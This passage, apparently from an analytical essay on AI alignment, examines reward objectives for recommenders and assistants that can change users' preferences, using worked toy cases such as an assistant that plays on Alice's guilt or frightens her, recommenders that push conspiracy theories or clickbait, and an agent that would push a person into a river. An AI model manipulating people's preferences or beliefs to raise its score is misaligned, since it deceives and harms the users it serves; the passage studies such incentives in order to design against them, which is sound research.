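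They also trained a model to infer users' preferences from their choices and predict how those preferences would change under a different recommender. They used 7,500 simulated ten-step histories for training and another 2,500 for checking the results. The model had to learn how preferences change, but it was given the rule by which users pick items based on their preferences, which nobody knows for real people.

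Ideally, they would have defined natural evolution as the course preferences would take if users could see and digest all the available content and had full control over how their preferences changed. Since nobody can observe such users, they used random recommendations instead. This removes the recommender's own choices from the reference, but not the influence of the catalogue. If most of the available articles were clickbait, a random selection would be mostly clickbait too, and the "natural" preferences would be those of someone who had read mostly clickbait.

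The experiment compared short-sighted recommenders, which optimise only for the current step, with long-horizon ones trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, measured against three sets of preferences. In these runs, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues computed the scores from the users' true rules of behaviour.

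| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Short-sighted, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by moving users' preferences to one part of the circle, away from where random recommendations would have taken them. What users ended up choosing was worth almost nothing by their starting preferences. With the penalty, the value by starting preferences rose to 6.21 and the value by natural preferences to 4.57. Engagement fell by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, though a company that earns its income from engagement might not consider it slight.

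The recommender without a penalty maximised engagement as judged by people's current preferences, which is real-time reward. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can restrain a system that gains from making people easier to please. It doesn't show the effect of adding a penalty to the initial-reward objective. The experiment uses scoring by starting preferences as part of the correction, whereas the penalty in the formula at the beginning of this section is meant to correct that scoring.

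The penalty also isn't a distance between preferences in the ordinary sense. It takes the items a user chose and subtracts their value under the reference preferences from their value under the current ones. Write r_now, r_start and r_nat for the value of an item under current, starting and natural preferences. With weights ν₁ and ν₂ on the two penalties, the score for each step is

$$r_{\text{now}}-\nu_1(r_{\text{now}}-r_{\text{start}})-\nu_2(r_{\text{now}}-r_{\text{nat}})=(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,r_{\text{now}}+\nu_1 r_{\text{start}}+\nu_2 r_{\text{nat}}$$

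The right-hand side is a weighted sum of three valuations. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three equally, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one-third. This makes their method closer to Pettigrew's weighted average of selves than to a penalty on how far preferences move. One of the three selves is hypothetical, the person who would have existed with random recommendations. The method also has the same problem of comparing different selves' numbers. In the simulation, the values are already on a common scale because every preference has the same strength by construction.

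This measure of distance from the starting preferences can be negative, unlike a true distance. For the penalised long-horizon recommender, engagement was 5.28 and the value by starting preferences was 6.21, so the "distance" was −0.93. Users liked the items slightly less than their starting selves would have. This counts as better than no change, because the measure rises as people become easier to please.

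Suppose ambitious Derek, who is also the natural Derek, rates a step as a poet at +5. Once he is unhappy and harder to please, he rates the same step at −10, and this measure puts his distance from natural evolution at −10 − 5 = −15. Because the distance is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus for making him miserable. The full score also includes his current rating of −10, which counts against making him miserable, but an objective that combined the initial reward with this penalty would omit that protection.

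In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues consider an objective called natural shifts reward, which ignores the person's current preferences and judges every step by the preferences they would have had if the AI had done nothing. The AI therefore no longer holds people to old wishes they would have outgrown. But Derek would have stayed ambitious, so the AI still pushes him into poetry. The objective also doesn't reward the AI for helping people become better than they would have been on their own.

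A developer outside a simulation would have to estimate these quantities, and the 2022 experiment also tested the penalised long-horizon recommender when it trained on the learned user model. Its three true scores added up to 15.52, compared with 16.05 when it trained directly on the simulated users. Learning from data therefore lowered the total by only about 3% in this setting.

The estimates were less reliable for the most harmful recommender, the unpenalised version trained on the learned model. Its estimated value by natural preferences was 1.48, but the true value was −1.83. Its estimated total was 7.17, more than twice the true total of 3.36. The estimates still ranked it below the penalised recommender, but a developer relying on them would have badly underestimated the harm it did.

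### A budget for influence

A designer can also set a limit on movement instead of a price. Kanwal and Tran propose this under the name bounded influence. They compare the person's preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The sum of these divergences over the whole interaction must not exceed a budget B, and the divergence at any one step must not exceed a cap, δ_max. Among the policies that satisfy both limits, the AI chooses the one that maximises an estimate of the person's experienced well-being, subject to other constraints such as not making their factual errors worse. Kanwal and Tran present this as a starting point and don't test it.

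Under a penalty, the AI can still move a person's preferences further if the extra reward is large enough, but no reward lets it exceed a budget. In the invented example, speeding up the drift uses 16.5 units. A budget of 10 rules this out even for a gain of a million points, while a budget of 20 allows it for a gain of a hundredth of a point, because movement within the budget isn't penalized. If a designer added the budget to the initial-reward objective, the AI would still be indifferent to preference changes within the limit. Alice's assistant would again have no reason to prefer the menu to the coaching if both fitted within B.

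A budget can also encourage offsetting. The five-step action used 12 units if the AI left the person's preferences where the action had moved them, but only 4.5 if it pushed them back afterwards. With a budget of 10, the AI can take the action only if it also reverses the effect.

The formula compares average preference states, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose long conversations with a chatbot are equally likely to leave Charlie three units more trusting or three units more suspicious than he would otherwise have been. The average doesn't move, so the divergence is zero, even though he is certain to end up three units from where he would have been. Averaging the distance over the possible outcomes, instead of measuring the distance between the averages, would give three.

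Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but Δ measures how far the person is from the baseline at time t, not how far they have moved since the previous step. With a cap of 1, an AI that moves someone steadily away from the baseline by 0.3 a step breaks the limit at the fourth step, when the gap reaches 1.2, although the speed hasn't changed. Yet an AI that moves someone by 1.8 in a single step, from 0.9 below the baseline to 0.9 above it, stays within the limit. Capping how much the person's position relative to the baseline changes at each step would come closer to the stated aim.

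Kanwal and Tran are more flexible about the baseline than most earlier work. They suggest that the right comparison for an AI tutor may be a human tutor instead of no tutor. A similar baseline would help Alice, whose chance of lapsing fell from seven in ten to three in ten with encouragement. If health-first counts as 0 and food-first as 1, the assistant diverges from inaction by 0.4 a day, and it uses up its budget by doing what she asked. Its divergence from a good human dietitian who would have had the same effect is zero. However, an assistant that helped her more than the dietitian would start using up its budget again.

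They also warn against using no intervention as the baseline when a person's current course involves serious harm, such as addiction or violence. If someone's drinking is getting steadily worse, the baseline is further decline, so both a penalty and a budget would count recovery as influence. Choosing a better baseline means deciding what the person ought to come to want, which a neutral measure of distance was supposed to avoid.

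### Evidence from real people

Neither set of experiments described above tested a penalty with real people. Krakovna and colleagues used gridworlds, and Carroll and colleagues used simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. Research on real people has instead measured the influence that such penalties are meant to limit.

Kanwal and Tran cite two large studies of Facebook. In one, researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 users and found that this shifted the emotions the users expressed. In the other, people chosen at random deactivated their accounts before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised, and reported greater well-being.

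The second study is closer to a natural baseline because some of the people in it did not use the system. But this comparison shows only how a group's preferences change on average. Any particular person either uses the system or doesn't, so the natural course of her own preferences always has to be predicted, and a penalty on changes in them depends on how good that prediction is.

Tracking preferences can also change them. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form a preference when someone asks for it, and that the wording affects what they prefer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the figures are equivalent. If an assistant questioned Alice every week to calculate its penalty, the questions might change her preferences too. Researchers could ask the same questions of a group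 without the assistant to help separate its other effects from those of the questions, but that group would not show what people come to want when nobody asks.

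## Giving the AI credit for the satisfaction of later selves

A penalty on how far preferences move treats a delighted later self and a miserable one alike. A designer who wants the AI to care about the difference can put the later self's own ratings into the score. The simplest way is to blend the initial-reward score with the real-time score:

$$U_\beta=(1-\beta)\,U_{\text{IR}}+\beta\,U_{\text{RT}}$$

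The weight β runs from 0, which gives the initial-reward objective, to 1, which gives real-time reward. When β is above 0, the AI is no longer indifferent to how the person's preferences change, because it gains β points if it can get the person to rate a step one point higher without changing anything else. Alice's assistant now has a reason to find out whether she is happy with the arrangement, and it will accept a slightly lower starting-preference score to spare her a lot of frustration.

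But the AI gains the same β points whether it raises the rating by changing what it does or by changing Alice so that she minds less. The weekly menu and the coaching that makes her think mostly about food lead to the same dinners, so they tie on the initial-reward score. If the coached Alice likes her dinners better, any β above zero makes the assistant choose the coaching, whereas the penalty on movement made it choose the menu.

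### A weight that protects Bob may not protect Derek

Suppose Bob starts with his ordinary opinions. He rates inaction at +10 and exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but as a believer he would rate exposure at +100. Over H steps, doing nothing scores 10H on both parts of the blend. Constant exposure scores −100H by his starting preferences. In real time, it scores −100 for the first step, when he still has his ordinary opinions, and +100 for each of the others. The blended score for constant exposure is therefore

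$$(1-\beta)(-100H)+\beta\,[100(H-1)-100]=-100H+200\beta(H-1)$$

This is more than 10H when

$$\beta>0.55\,\frac{H}{H-1}$$

The threshold is 0.825 over three steps and about 0.61 over ten, and it falls towards 0.55 as the horizon grows very long. Allowing plans that start the exposure later or stop it sooner doesn't change the threshold, because whenever such a plan beats doing nothing, constant exposure does too.

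Derek's case requires a high β instead of a low one. In a simplified version, the AI decides once, at the start, whether to make him a poet permanently. Ambitious Derek rates each of the ten steps at +20 if he is a poet and 0 if he isn't. If the AI makes him a poet, he is still ambitious during the first step, but he rates the other nine at −10 as he lives through them. Making him a poet therefore scores 200 by his starting preferences and 20 − 90 = −70 in real time. Giving the real-time score a weight of β produces a blended score of 200 − 270β, so the AI refrains only if β is above about 0.74.

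| β | Score for exposing Bob throughout (inaction scores 100) | Score for making Derek a poet (inaction scores 0) | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | 200 | Leaves Bob alone, makes Derek a poet |
| 0.5 | −100 | 65 | Leaves Bob alone, makes Derek a poet |
| 0.7 | 260 | 11 | Converts Bob, makes Derek a poet |
| 0.8 | 440 | −16 | Converts Bob, leaves Derek alone |
| 1 | 800 | −70 | Converts Bob, leaves Derek alone |

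No value of β leaves both men alone, and between 0.61 and 0.74 the AI interferes with both.

The conflict depends on how badly Derek wanted to be a poet. If his starting self rates the life at +5 instead of +20, making him a poet scores 50 by his starting preferences and −85 in real time. The AI then refrains if β is above about 0.37, so any β between 0.37 and 0.61 protects both him and Bob. More generally, if ambitious Derek rates each step as a poet at g and unhappy Derek rates it at −d, the threshold is

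$$\beta>\frac{g}{g+d}\cdot\frac{H}{H-1}$$

Bob's threshold contains the same factor of H/(H − 1), so changing the horizon can't resolve the conflict. A workable β exists only if g/(g + d) is below 0.55. With d at 10, g must be below about 12.2.

A defender of the blend could accept the result for the more ambitious Derek, because he wants the life twice as much as his later self dislikes it, and people do sometimes knowingly choose an unhappy vocation. But for nine of the ten steps, the +20 represents a wish that Derek no longer has. The designer wanted help deciding whether that wish should still outweigh his misery, and choosing β only stipulates an answer.

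### Points on different scales

These thresholds depend on treating a point from one self as worth as much as a point from another. Suppose the method that learned the reward functions had recorded the later selves' ratings on a scale twice as wide, so that believing Bob gives +200 and unhappy Derek gives −20. Neither of them wants anything different, but over ten steps the threshold for exposing Bob falls from 0.61 to 0.41, and the one for sparing the more ambitious Derek falls from 0.74 to 0.56. An AI with a β of 0.5 would now convert Bob, whom it would have left alone under the original scale.

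Real-time reward depends on a second contested assumption, that ratings at different times can be added together. Carroll and colleagues accept it for all the objectives they study, but they try to stay neutral on comparing different selves. A designer who uses the blend must accept both assumptions.

One of their examples shows how much can go wrong. A person has two possible selves, and both would rather the AI did nothing.

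| What the AI does | Starting self's rating | Influenced self's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 25 |
| Influences the person | 0 | 20 |

Influencing the person produces or maintains the influenced self, and doing nothing brings back the starting self. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50 points of real-time reward, while influencing the person at every step except the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. An AI that maximizes this reward therefore influences the person, even though neither self wants it to.

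The blend has the same fault at fairly low weights. The influencing plan scores only 5 by the starting preferences, so its blended score is 5 + 180β, which exceeds 50 when β is above 0.25. The blend protected both Bob and the milder Derek at weights from 0.37 to 0.61, so all of those weights fail here.

If the influenced self gave 20 points fewer for everything, the two columns would match and the incentive would disappear. The extra 20 points might reflect a happier life, and someone could then argue that the AI should bring about the influenced self. Or they might mean only that this self scores more generously. Carroll and colleagues consider the first possibility but would still respect the person's wishes, since both selves agree about what the AI should do.

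### Counting only the shortfalls

A designer could stop paying the AI for contentment and only deduct points when it leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it. Let bₜ be the real-time reward the person would have had at step t if the AI had done nothing. The score is

$$U_{\text{short}}=U_{\text{IR}}-\kappa\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\max\big(0,\;b_t-R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big)$$

where κ is the number of points deducted for each point of shortfall. If the person rates a step above bₜ, the AI gains nothing extra.

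This version works, though no value of β did. Exposing Bob throughout still scores −1,000 by his starting preferences. The first exposure falls 110 points short of his usual +10, and his later ratings of +100 add nothing to the AI's score. The total is −1,000 − 110κ, against 100 for doing nothing, so the AI leaves him alone whatever κ is. The more ambitious Derek falls 10 points short at nine steps, so the poet's life scores 200 − 90κ, and the AI leaves him alone if κ is above about 2.2. A κ of 3 would protect both men, as well as the person whose two selves agree.

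The weakness is that a shortfall disappears if the person stops minding. Suppose that after one unhappy step as a poet, the AI could persuade Derek to accept his life, so that he rated each remaining step at 0. With κ at 3, making him a poet and leaving him unhappy is worth 200 − 270 = −70, so the AI doesn't do it. Making him a poet and then persuading him to accept it is worth 200 − 30 = 170, so the AI goes ahead with a plan it would have rejected if it couldn't persuade him.

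This resembles the offsetting in the previous section, where an AI moved a person's preferences and then pushed them back. Here, however, the second push only brings Derek to the point where he no longer complains, rather than restoring his original preferences. The AI has no reason to push him further, because a rating above 0 earns nothing extra, whereas under the blend each additional point would earn another β.

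The inaction level can also be a very low standard. If someone would have rated every day at −50 without the AI, an AI that keeps them at −50 causes no shortfall. Their later self's preferences affect the score only if things get worse than that.

### Caring about whoever comes next

Researchers working on side effects have tested a similar kind of credit for other agents. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, imagine an AI that completes a task and leaves the world for others to use. They describe what those others want with value functions. A value function V gives the total reward that an agent can expect from a given state onwards. Leaving out a discount for delay, the AI's reward for its final step is

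$$\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

Here r₁ is the AI's own reward, s′ is the state it leaves the world in, and P(V) is the probability that V describes whoever comes next. For earlier steps, the AI receives only the first term. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients".

In the main experiment, two agents share a small simulated workshop. Each must collect wood and a hammer, use the only key to enter a factory, build a box and leave. Agents lose a point for each step. In one version, both agents move at the same time, and throughout the task the AI receives the other agent's reward multiplied by α₂. The table gives the results with α₁ set to 1.

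| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the AI does | AI's reward | Other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| From about 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The AI loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so a weight just above 1/90 on the other agent's reward is enough to make the AI return it. A tiny weight on Alice's later self had a similar effect earlier. If the weight is above 1, the AI gives up 8 points so that the other agent can gain 8, which leaves their combined reward unchanged.

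Higher weights can also be wasteful. In another version the agents take turns, and an AI with a high enough weight carries extra materials to the factory for its successor, even though the successor could have fetched them just as easily or more easily. In a separate example, an AI, a gardener and a third agent are all heading for an exit, and the shortest route crosses the gardener's flowers. With no weight on the gardener, the AI tramples the flowers, and with a weight of 1 it walks round them. With a weight of 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way too. A designer who gave one later self a very large weight could expect the AI to make the person's other selves worse off in the same way.

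Alamdari and colleagues also propose a shortfall-only version, which replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. They illustrate it with agents who take turns playing with a doll. An AI that maximises the expected value for the others leaves the doll closer to most of them. An AI using the shortfall-only version leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one agent worse off.

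They concede that this AI might still do harm and then just enough good to cancel it out. V is a total, so a gain in one part of an agent's future can offset a loss in another. Comparing Derek's ratings step by step, as in the formula for U_short, stops later gains from making up for earlier losses, but it doesn't stop the AI from changing how he rates a step.

In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) present the same method as a way for an AI to respect people with different values. They mention giving larger coefficients to whoever has the lowest expected return. Applied to one person's selves, this would give unhappy Derek more weight. But the AI would again need a common scale to know which self is worst off. The 2021 paper acknowledges that agents' rewards may be on very different scales and that adjusting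 the coefficients to correct for this may be hard.

Two further difficulties arise when the "others" are the later selves of the person the AI is serving. The first is that the AI receives the credit only when it finishes, so if it expects a poor final mark, it may do better by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this won't happen if the AI loses points at every step, rewards aren't discounted for delay, and the AI has some way of being sure to finish. Alice's assistant doesn't meet the first condition, because it earns points for each day of encouragement, so it could put off the day when she takes charge of her own meals and gives her verdict.

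The other, more basic difficulty is that Alice's assistant can change what she wants, and so can change which value function describes her. In the workshop, the AI can change what the other agent has to work with but not what that agent wants. If P(V) follows Alice's actual preferences, the assistant can raise its score by making an easily satisfied Alice more likely. If the designer fixes P(V) in advance, the assistant can't gain this way, but it may earn credit for satisfying an Alice who never exists.

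### Judging by the preferences a person would have had

Natural shifts reward, mentioned in the previous section, fixes the probabilities in advance:

$$U_{\text{NS}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The inner sum weights every possible preference state by its probability under the inaction policy, π_noop. The AI can't alter those probabilities, because they describe what would happen if it did nothing. Making someone easier to please therefore earns it no direct reward. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) credits Everitt and colleagues with showing this for a recommender that serves people according to the preferences they would have had without it. The AI may still have an incentive to change preferences to influence how people act, as it did under the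 initial-reward objective.

Natural shifts reward reduces the influence of a person's starting preferences. Suppose Bob is a believer when the AI starts work. Left alone, he would return to his ordinary opinions after one step, so the objective uses a believer's ratings to score only the first step. The AI exposes him once and then leaves him alone, whereas under the initial-reward objective it would expose him for as long as it ran.

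This improvement depends on the AI keeping to one plan. Carroll and colleagues find that if the AI instead makes a new plan at each step, working out Bob's natural evolution again from his present state, it exposes him every time. Each exposure keeps him a believer, so the first step of each new plan is again scored by a believer's ratings.

The larger problem is that this objective, like the original one, leaves out the preferences the person actually develops. Once the probabilities are fixed, the inner sum is just a reward function that changes on a schedule set before the AI began, so the backward induction used for the starting preferences works here too. If preferences don't affect outside events, the AI won't give up any points to cause or prevent a change in them.

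This is why an AI trained on natural shifts reward still pushes Derek into poetry in the Writer's Curse. Unhappy Derek has zero probability if the AI does nothing, so his ratings of −10 don't count toward the score. In the simplified version with one choice, making him a poet earns the full 200 points.

The same problem occurs in the clickbait example. Doing nothing there means serving news, which never disillusions anyone, so the disillusioned readers' ratings don't count and the AI serves clickbait at every step. In both examples, the unhappy self gets no weight because it exists only as a result of what the AI did.

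Alice's case goes wrong in a different way. Left alone, she would lapse in seven cases out of ten. Suppose this holds for every day after the first, and take her earlier ratings of encouragement (+4 when she is health-first, −2 when she is food-first) and of soothing and fast food (−6 and +10). On any later day, natural shifts reward values the two actions at

$$0.3\times4+0.7\times(-2)=-0.2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3\times(-6)+0.7\times10=5.2$$

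So the assistant orders fast food, even if Alice has kept her resolution and rates the order at −6. Without the assistant she would probably have lapsed, and it serves the preferences she would have had then. She had asked for an assistant precisely to avoid that lapse.

Natural shifts reward can also fail to credit changes that people are glad of. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* objects that neither scoring by counterfactual preferences nor penalising unnatural shifts takes account of whether a user welcomes a shift. Suppose someone who dislikes opera asks an AI to help them learn to love it, and it succeeds. Without the AI they would still dislike opera, so the score counts each opera evening they now enjoy as a boring one. The paper proposes learning people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences.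 These would distinguish the opera lover from Bob, unless the AI had changed them too.

A designer could try to account for the missing later self by subtracting κ points from the natural shifts score for each point of shortfall. Derek's starting and natural preferences are the same, so the figures don't change. If κ is above about 2.2, the AI leaves him alone unless it can talk him into accepting his life as a poet. If it can, it still gains 170 points by making him one. The deduction doesn't help the opera lover, because it counts only ratings below the inaction level and theirs have gone up.

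## Whether any correction avoids paying for manipulation

Blended scores and deductions for shortfalls can both reward the AI for changing how the person later judges things. A short derivation shows why this problem recurs.

### A dilemma for corrected scores

As before, τ is a complete course of outside states and actions. Write ϑ = (θ₁, …, θ_H) for the preferences the person actually develops, and suppose a designer adds a correction C to the initial-reward score:

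$$U=U_{\text{IR}}(\tau)+C(\tau,\vartheta)$$

If C doesn't depend on ϑ, two policies that agree on the probability of every τ still have the same expected score, so the AI remains indifferent to whether the person's later self is happy or miserable with those events. The natural shifts reward has this defect.

If C does depend on ϑ, then for some τ there are two courses of preferences, ϑ and ϑ′, with

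$$\Delta=C(\tau,\vartheta)-C(\tau,\vartheta')>0$$

An AI that can bring about ϑ instead of ϑ′ gains by doing so whenever it loses fewer than Δ points elsewhere in its score. The designer wanted the AI to give up points to spare Alice frustration, but an AI that does this will also give up points to change what frustrates her.

In the causal diagrams described earlier, the correction adds an arrow from the person's preferences to the score, so the AI can have an incentive to control those preferences.

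### When the uninfluenced course ranks highest

The dilemma applies less to a penalty on distance from natural evolution. That penalty is zero while the person follows their natural course, so the AI can't reduce it by steering them. Steering reduces the penalty only if the AI's other actions have already moved the person off that course, which is the offsetting described earlier, or if the predicted course was wrong.

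Suppose the designer predicts that Alice, left alone, would lapse on day four of ten. The prediction is wrong, and when the AI leaves her alone she keeps her resolution for all ten days. If the two preference states are one unit apart and λ is 1, the AI loses one point a day from day four onwards, or seven points in all. It would score higher by tempting her to lapse on day four.

The stepwise baseline avoids both problems, because pushing the person's preferences in any direction increases the penalty. A correction can therefore depend on the AI's effect on preferences without rewarding any steering. But this penalty doesn't depend on how satisfied the person is, so it gives the AI no reason to help someone who is already miserable. The rest of the score can still reward manipulation. The AI will frighten Alice about heart disease if the extra healthy meals add more to its score than the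 penalty subtracts.

The dilemma applies in full to corrections that rank later preferences by how satisfied the person is. These are the corrections that make the AI give weight to the later self.

### Influence by honest and dishonest means

A system can have a reason to influence someone without having a reason to manipulate them. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health programmes deliberately shape what people want. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises. The system is useful only if it changes what the student believes, and a student can knowingly ask for that change.

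Whether influence is manipulative depends largely on the means used, which the corrections discussed so far don't assess. Suppose Alice's contentment with her meal plan is worth 10 points to her AI assistant. Honestly explaining why the plan suits her leaves her content six times in ten, while playing on her guilt leaves her content eight times in ten. The honest explanation scores 6 points on average and the guilt trip scores 8, so the assistant plays on her guilt. If the honest explanation worked nine times in ten, the assistant would use that instead.

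Such a score rewards manipulation whenever manipulation is the most effective method available. How often that happens depends on the AI's abilities and on the person. Carroll and colleagues (2023) note that a system with little power over people will probably have no incentive to change them, whereas one that can influence them easily often will. They add that a longer horizon gives a system more opportunities to do so. An assistant that is honest because it is bad at manipulation may therefore stop being honest when its developers improve it.

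### Requiring preferences to take their natural course

A designer can also forbid changes in preferences instead of putting a price on them. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose constrained real-time reward, which maximises real-time reward among the policies that leave the natural evolution of preferences exactly as it was:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{\text{RT}}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

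This score counts the later Alice's own ratings. The AI can't raise the score by making Alice more likely to become easily pleased, because every sequence of preferences must keep the probability it would have had if the AI had done nothing. For the same reason, the AI can't change her preferences and then change them back.

However, the constraint covers only overall probabilities, so an AI could satisfy it and still manipulate someone. Suppose Alice's town announces each week whether next week's event will be an opera or a football match, and the two are equally likely. Left alone, she is equally likely to want either, regardless of which one is on. An AI that can steer her tastes could make her want whichever event is coming. Her ratings would rise because she would always get what she wanted. The AI would still satisfy the constraint, because she would want opera in half of all weeks,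 in the same random pattern as before. Under the definition Carroll and colleagues use, the AI would not have influenced her at all.

A designer could close this gap by requiring her preferences to follow their natural course separately for each programme of events. But this would tighten a constraint that is already very strict. A preference state includes beliefs, so the AI cannot tell Alice a fact about cholesterol if this changes how she rates her dinners. It also cannot give her the encouragement she asked for, because that makes her less likely to lapse. Allowing small departures would turn the constraint into a budget for influence, with the problems described earlier.

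### Giving every reachable self a veto

Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective, ParetoUD, that permits influence if no version of the person would prefer inaction (π_noop). Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score of policy π when every step is scored using preference state θ. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ the person could reach under some policy. The AI must choose a UD policy that is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other UD policy is at least as good for every θ and better for at least one. ParetoUD doesn't need a common scale because it never compares scores across preference states.

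Taylor's choice between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher is a case where ParetoUD permits action. These invented ratings fit the example:

| | Staying stuck | Becoming a cook | Becoming a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor while stuck | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Every self rates both careers above staying stuck, so the AI may persuade Taylor to take up either. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, because no self can rate inaction below inaction, but it isn't Pareto efficient here because every self prefers either career. Neither career is better than the other for every self, so the objective doesn't rank them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a fairness rule could. Constrained real-time reward would leave Taylor stuck, because persuading Taylor changes Taylor's preferences.

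ParetoUD can also produce compromises. In Alice's earlier figures, three days of encouragement were worth 12 points to her health-first self and −6 to her food-first self. Three days of soothing and fast food were worth −18 to her health-first self and 30 to her food-first self. If both selves rate inaction at 0, each rejects one of these plans. But two days of encouragement and one of soothing and fast food are worth 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 to health-first Alice and −2 − 2 + 10 = 6 to food-first Alice. Both selves prefer this to having no assistant, although Alice originally asked the assistant to refuse every request for fast food.

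Carroll and colleagues' five main examples leave less room for compromise.

| Example | Constrained real-time reward | ParetoUD |
|---|---|---|
| Bob and conspiracy theories | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Derek and poetry | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Clickbait | Serves news, which counts as doing nothing | Serves news, which counts as doing nothing |
| Diana and her trainer | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |
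| The water drinker | Does nothing | Raises his target to three |

They think the results for Bob, Derek and the clickbait readers are desirable. They have reservations about leaving Diana or the water drinker alone, and find it hard to say whether raising the water drinker's target would be desirable.

These results partly reflect how Carroll and colleagues built the examples. Every alternative to inaction changes the person's preferences, so constrained real-time reward could hardly have allowed anything but inaction. If the AI could put a second glass of water on the man's desk without changing his target, both objectives would permit it. A real assistant would have many such options.

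The AI would also have to satisfy many more possible selves. If each of 100 reachable selves had an independent 1% chance of objecting to an action, the action would avoid every veto only about 37% of the time. Some of those selves might exist only if someone manipulated the person, but their vetoes would still count. No self can veto inaction, because it is the standard of comparison, so it passes even though energised Diana rates being left alone at −100. Carroll and colleagues say that if only inaction passes, developers should perhaps reconsider building the system at all.

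### What a veto can miss

Carroll and colleagues describe ParetoUD as guaranteeing no harm to any self. The water drinker shows how limited that guarantee is. When the AI raises his target, his rating of his own situation falls from −1 to −5. ParetoUD permits this because both the original man and the anxious man would rather drink two units than one. It doesn't compare −5 with −1, since that would require a common scale. In this model the AI has to frighten him, because every self prefers the result to inaction.

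EU_θ(π) depends on outside events, the AI's actions and a fixed θ, but not on which preferences the person later develops. ParetoUD is therefore still indifferent to preference change, even though it evaluates outside events using the preferences of every self the person could become.

Requiring Pareto efficiency can even favour a change that the starting self would dread. Suppose all of Alice's possible selves prefer both the weekly menu and the coaching to inaction. Most rate the two equally because they lead to the same dinners, but the food-obsessed Alice whom the coaching would create rates the coaching higher. The menu then isn't Pareto efficient, because the coaching is at least as good for every self and better for one. The AI has to choose the coaching because of a preference that Alice may never have unless it coaches her.

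To apply the veto, a designer would also need to know what a person's possible future selves would want. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from other people already in the relevant state. Unhappy poets could tell a designer how Derek might feel, if his preferences work like theirs.

### Ignoring effects that run through preferences

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes scoring an AI on the effects of its actions, except those that occur through changes to "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's preferences or political beliefs. A part is delicate if designers can't easily write a reward for it and an AI could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it.

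When the AI considers an action a, the calculation assumes that the person's preferences will follow the course θ̄ that they would take after some default action. The score is

$$U_{\text{path}}(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k}R\big(s_k(a,\bar\theta),\,\bar\theta_k\big)\right]$$

where s_k(a, θ̄) is the outside state at step k if the AI takes action a but the person's preferences follow θ̄. A designer can estimate θ̄ by simulating a trusted policy, by using a rule for how preferences usually develop, or by holding them at their present values.

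The path-specific objective removes an incentive that natural shifts reward leaves in place. Health-first Alice sticks to her meal plan nine times in ten, which is worth 3 points an evening by her starting preferences. Suppose that terrifying her about heart disease would make her stick to it every time, which is worth 4. Natural shifts reward holds fixed the preferences used to judge her dinners, but her actual fear still affects what she eats, so the AI can gain by frightening her. The path-specific objective scores the AI as if she behaved as she would have without the scare, so the AI gains nothing by scaring her. The AI also gets no points for improving her meals through honest encouragement that strengthens her resolve.

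In a toy example from the paper, an AI tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the short way, and the AI can push them into a river to get past. An ordinary AI pushes them. An AI with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because its objective is calculated as if the person stays put whatever the AI does. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this AI takes the short way.

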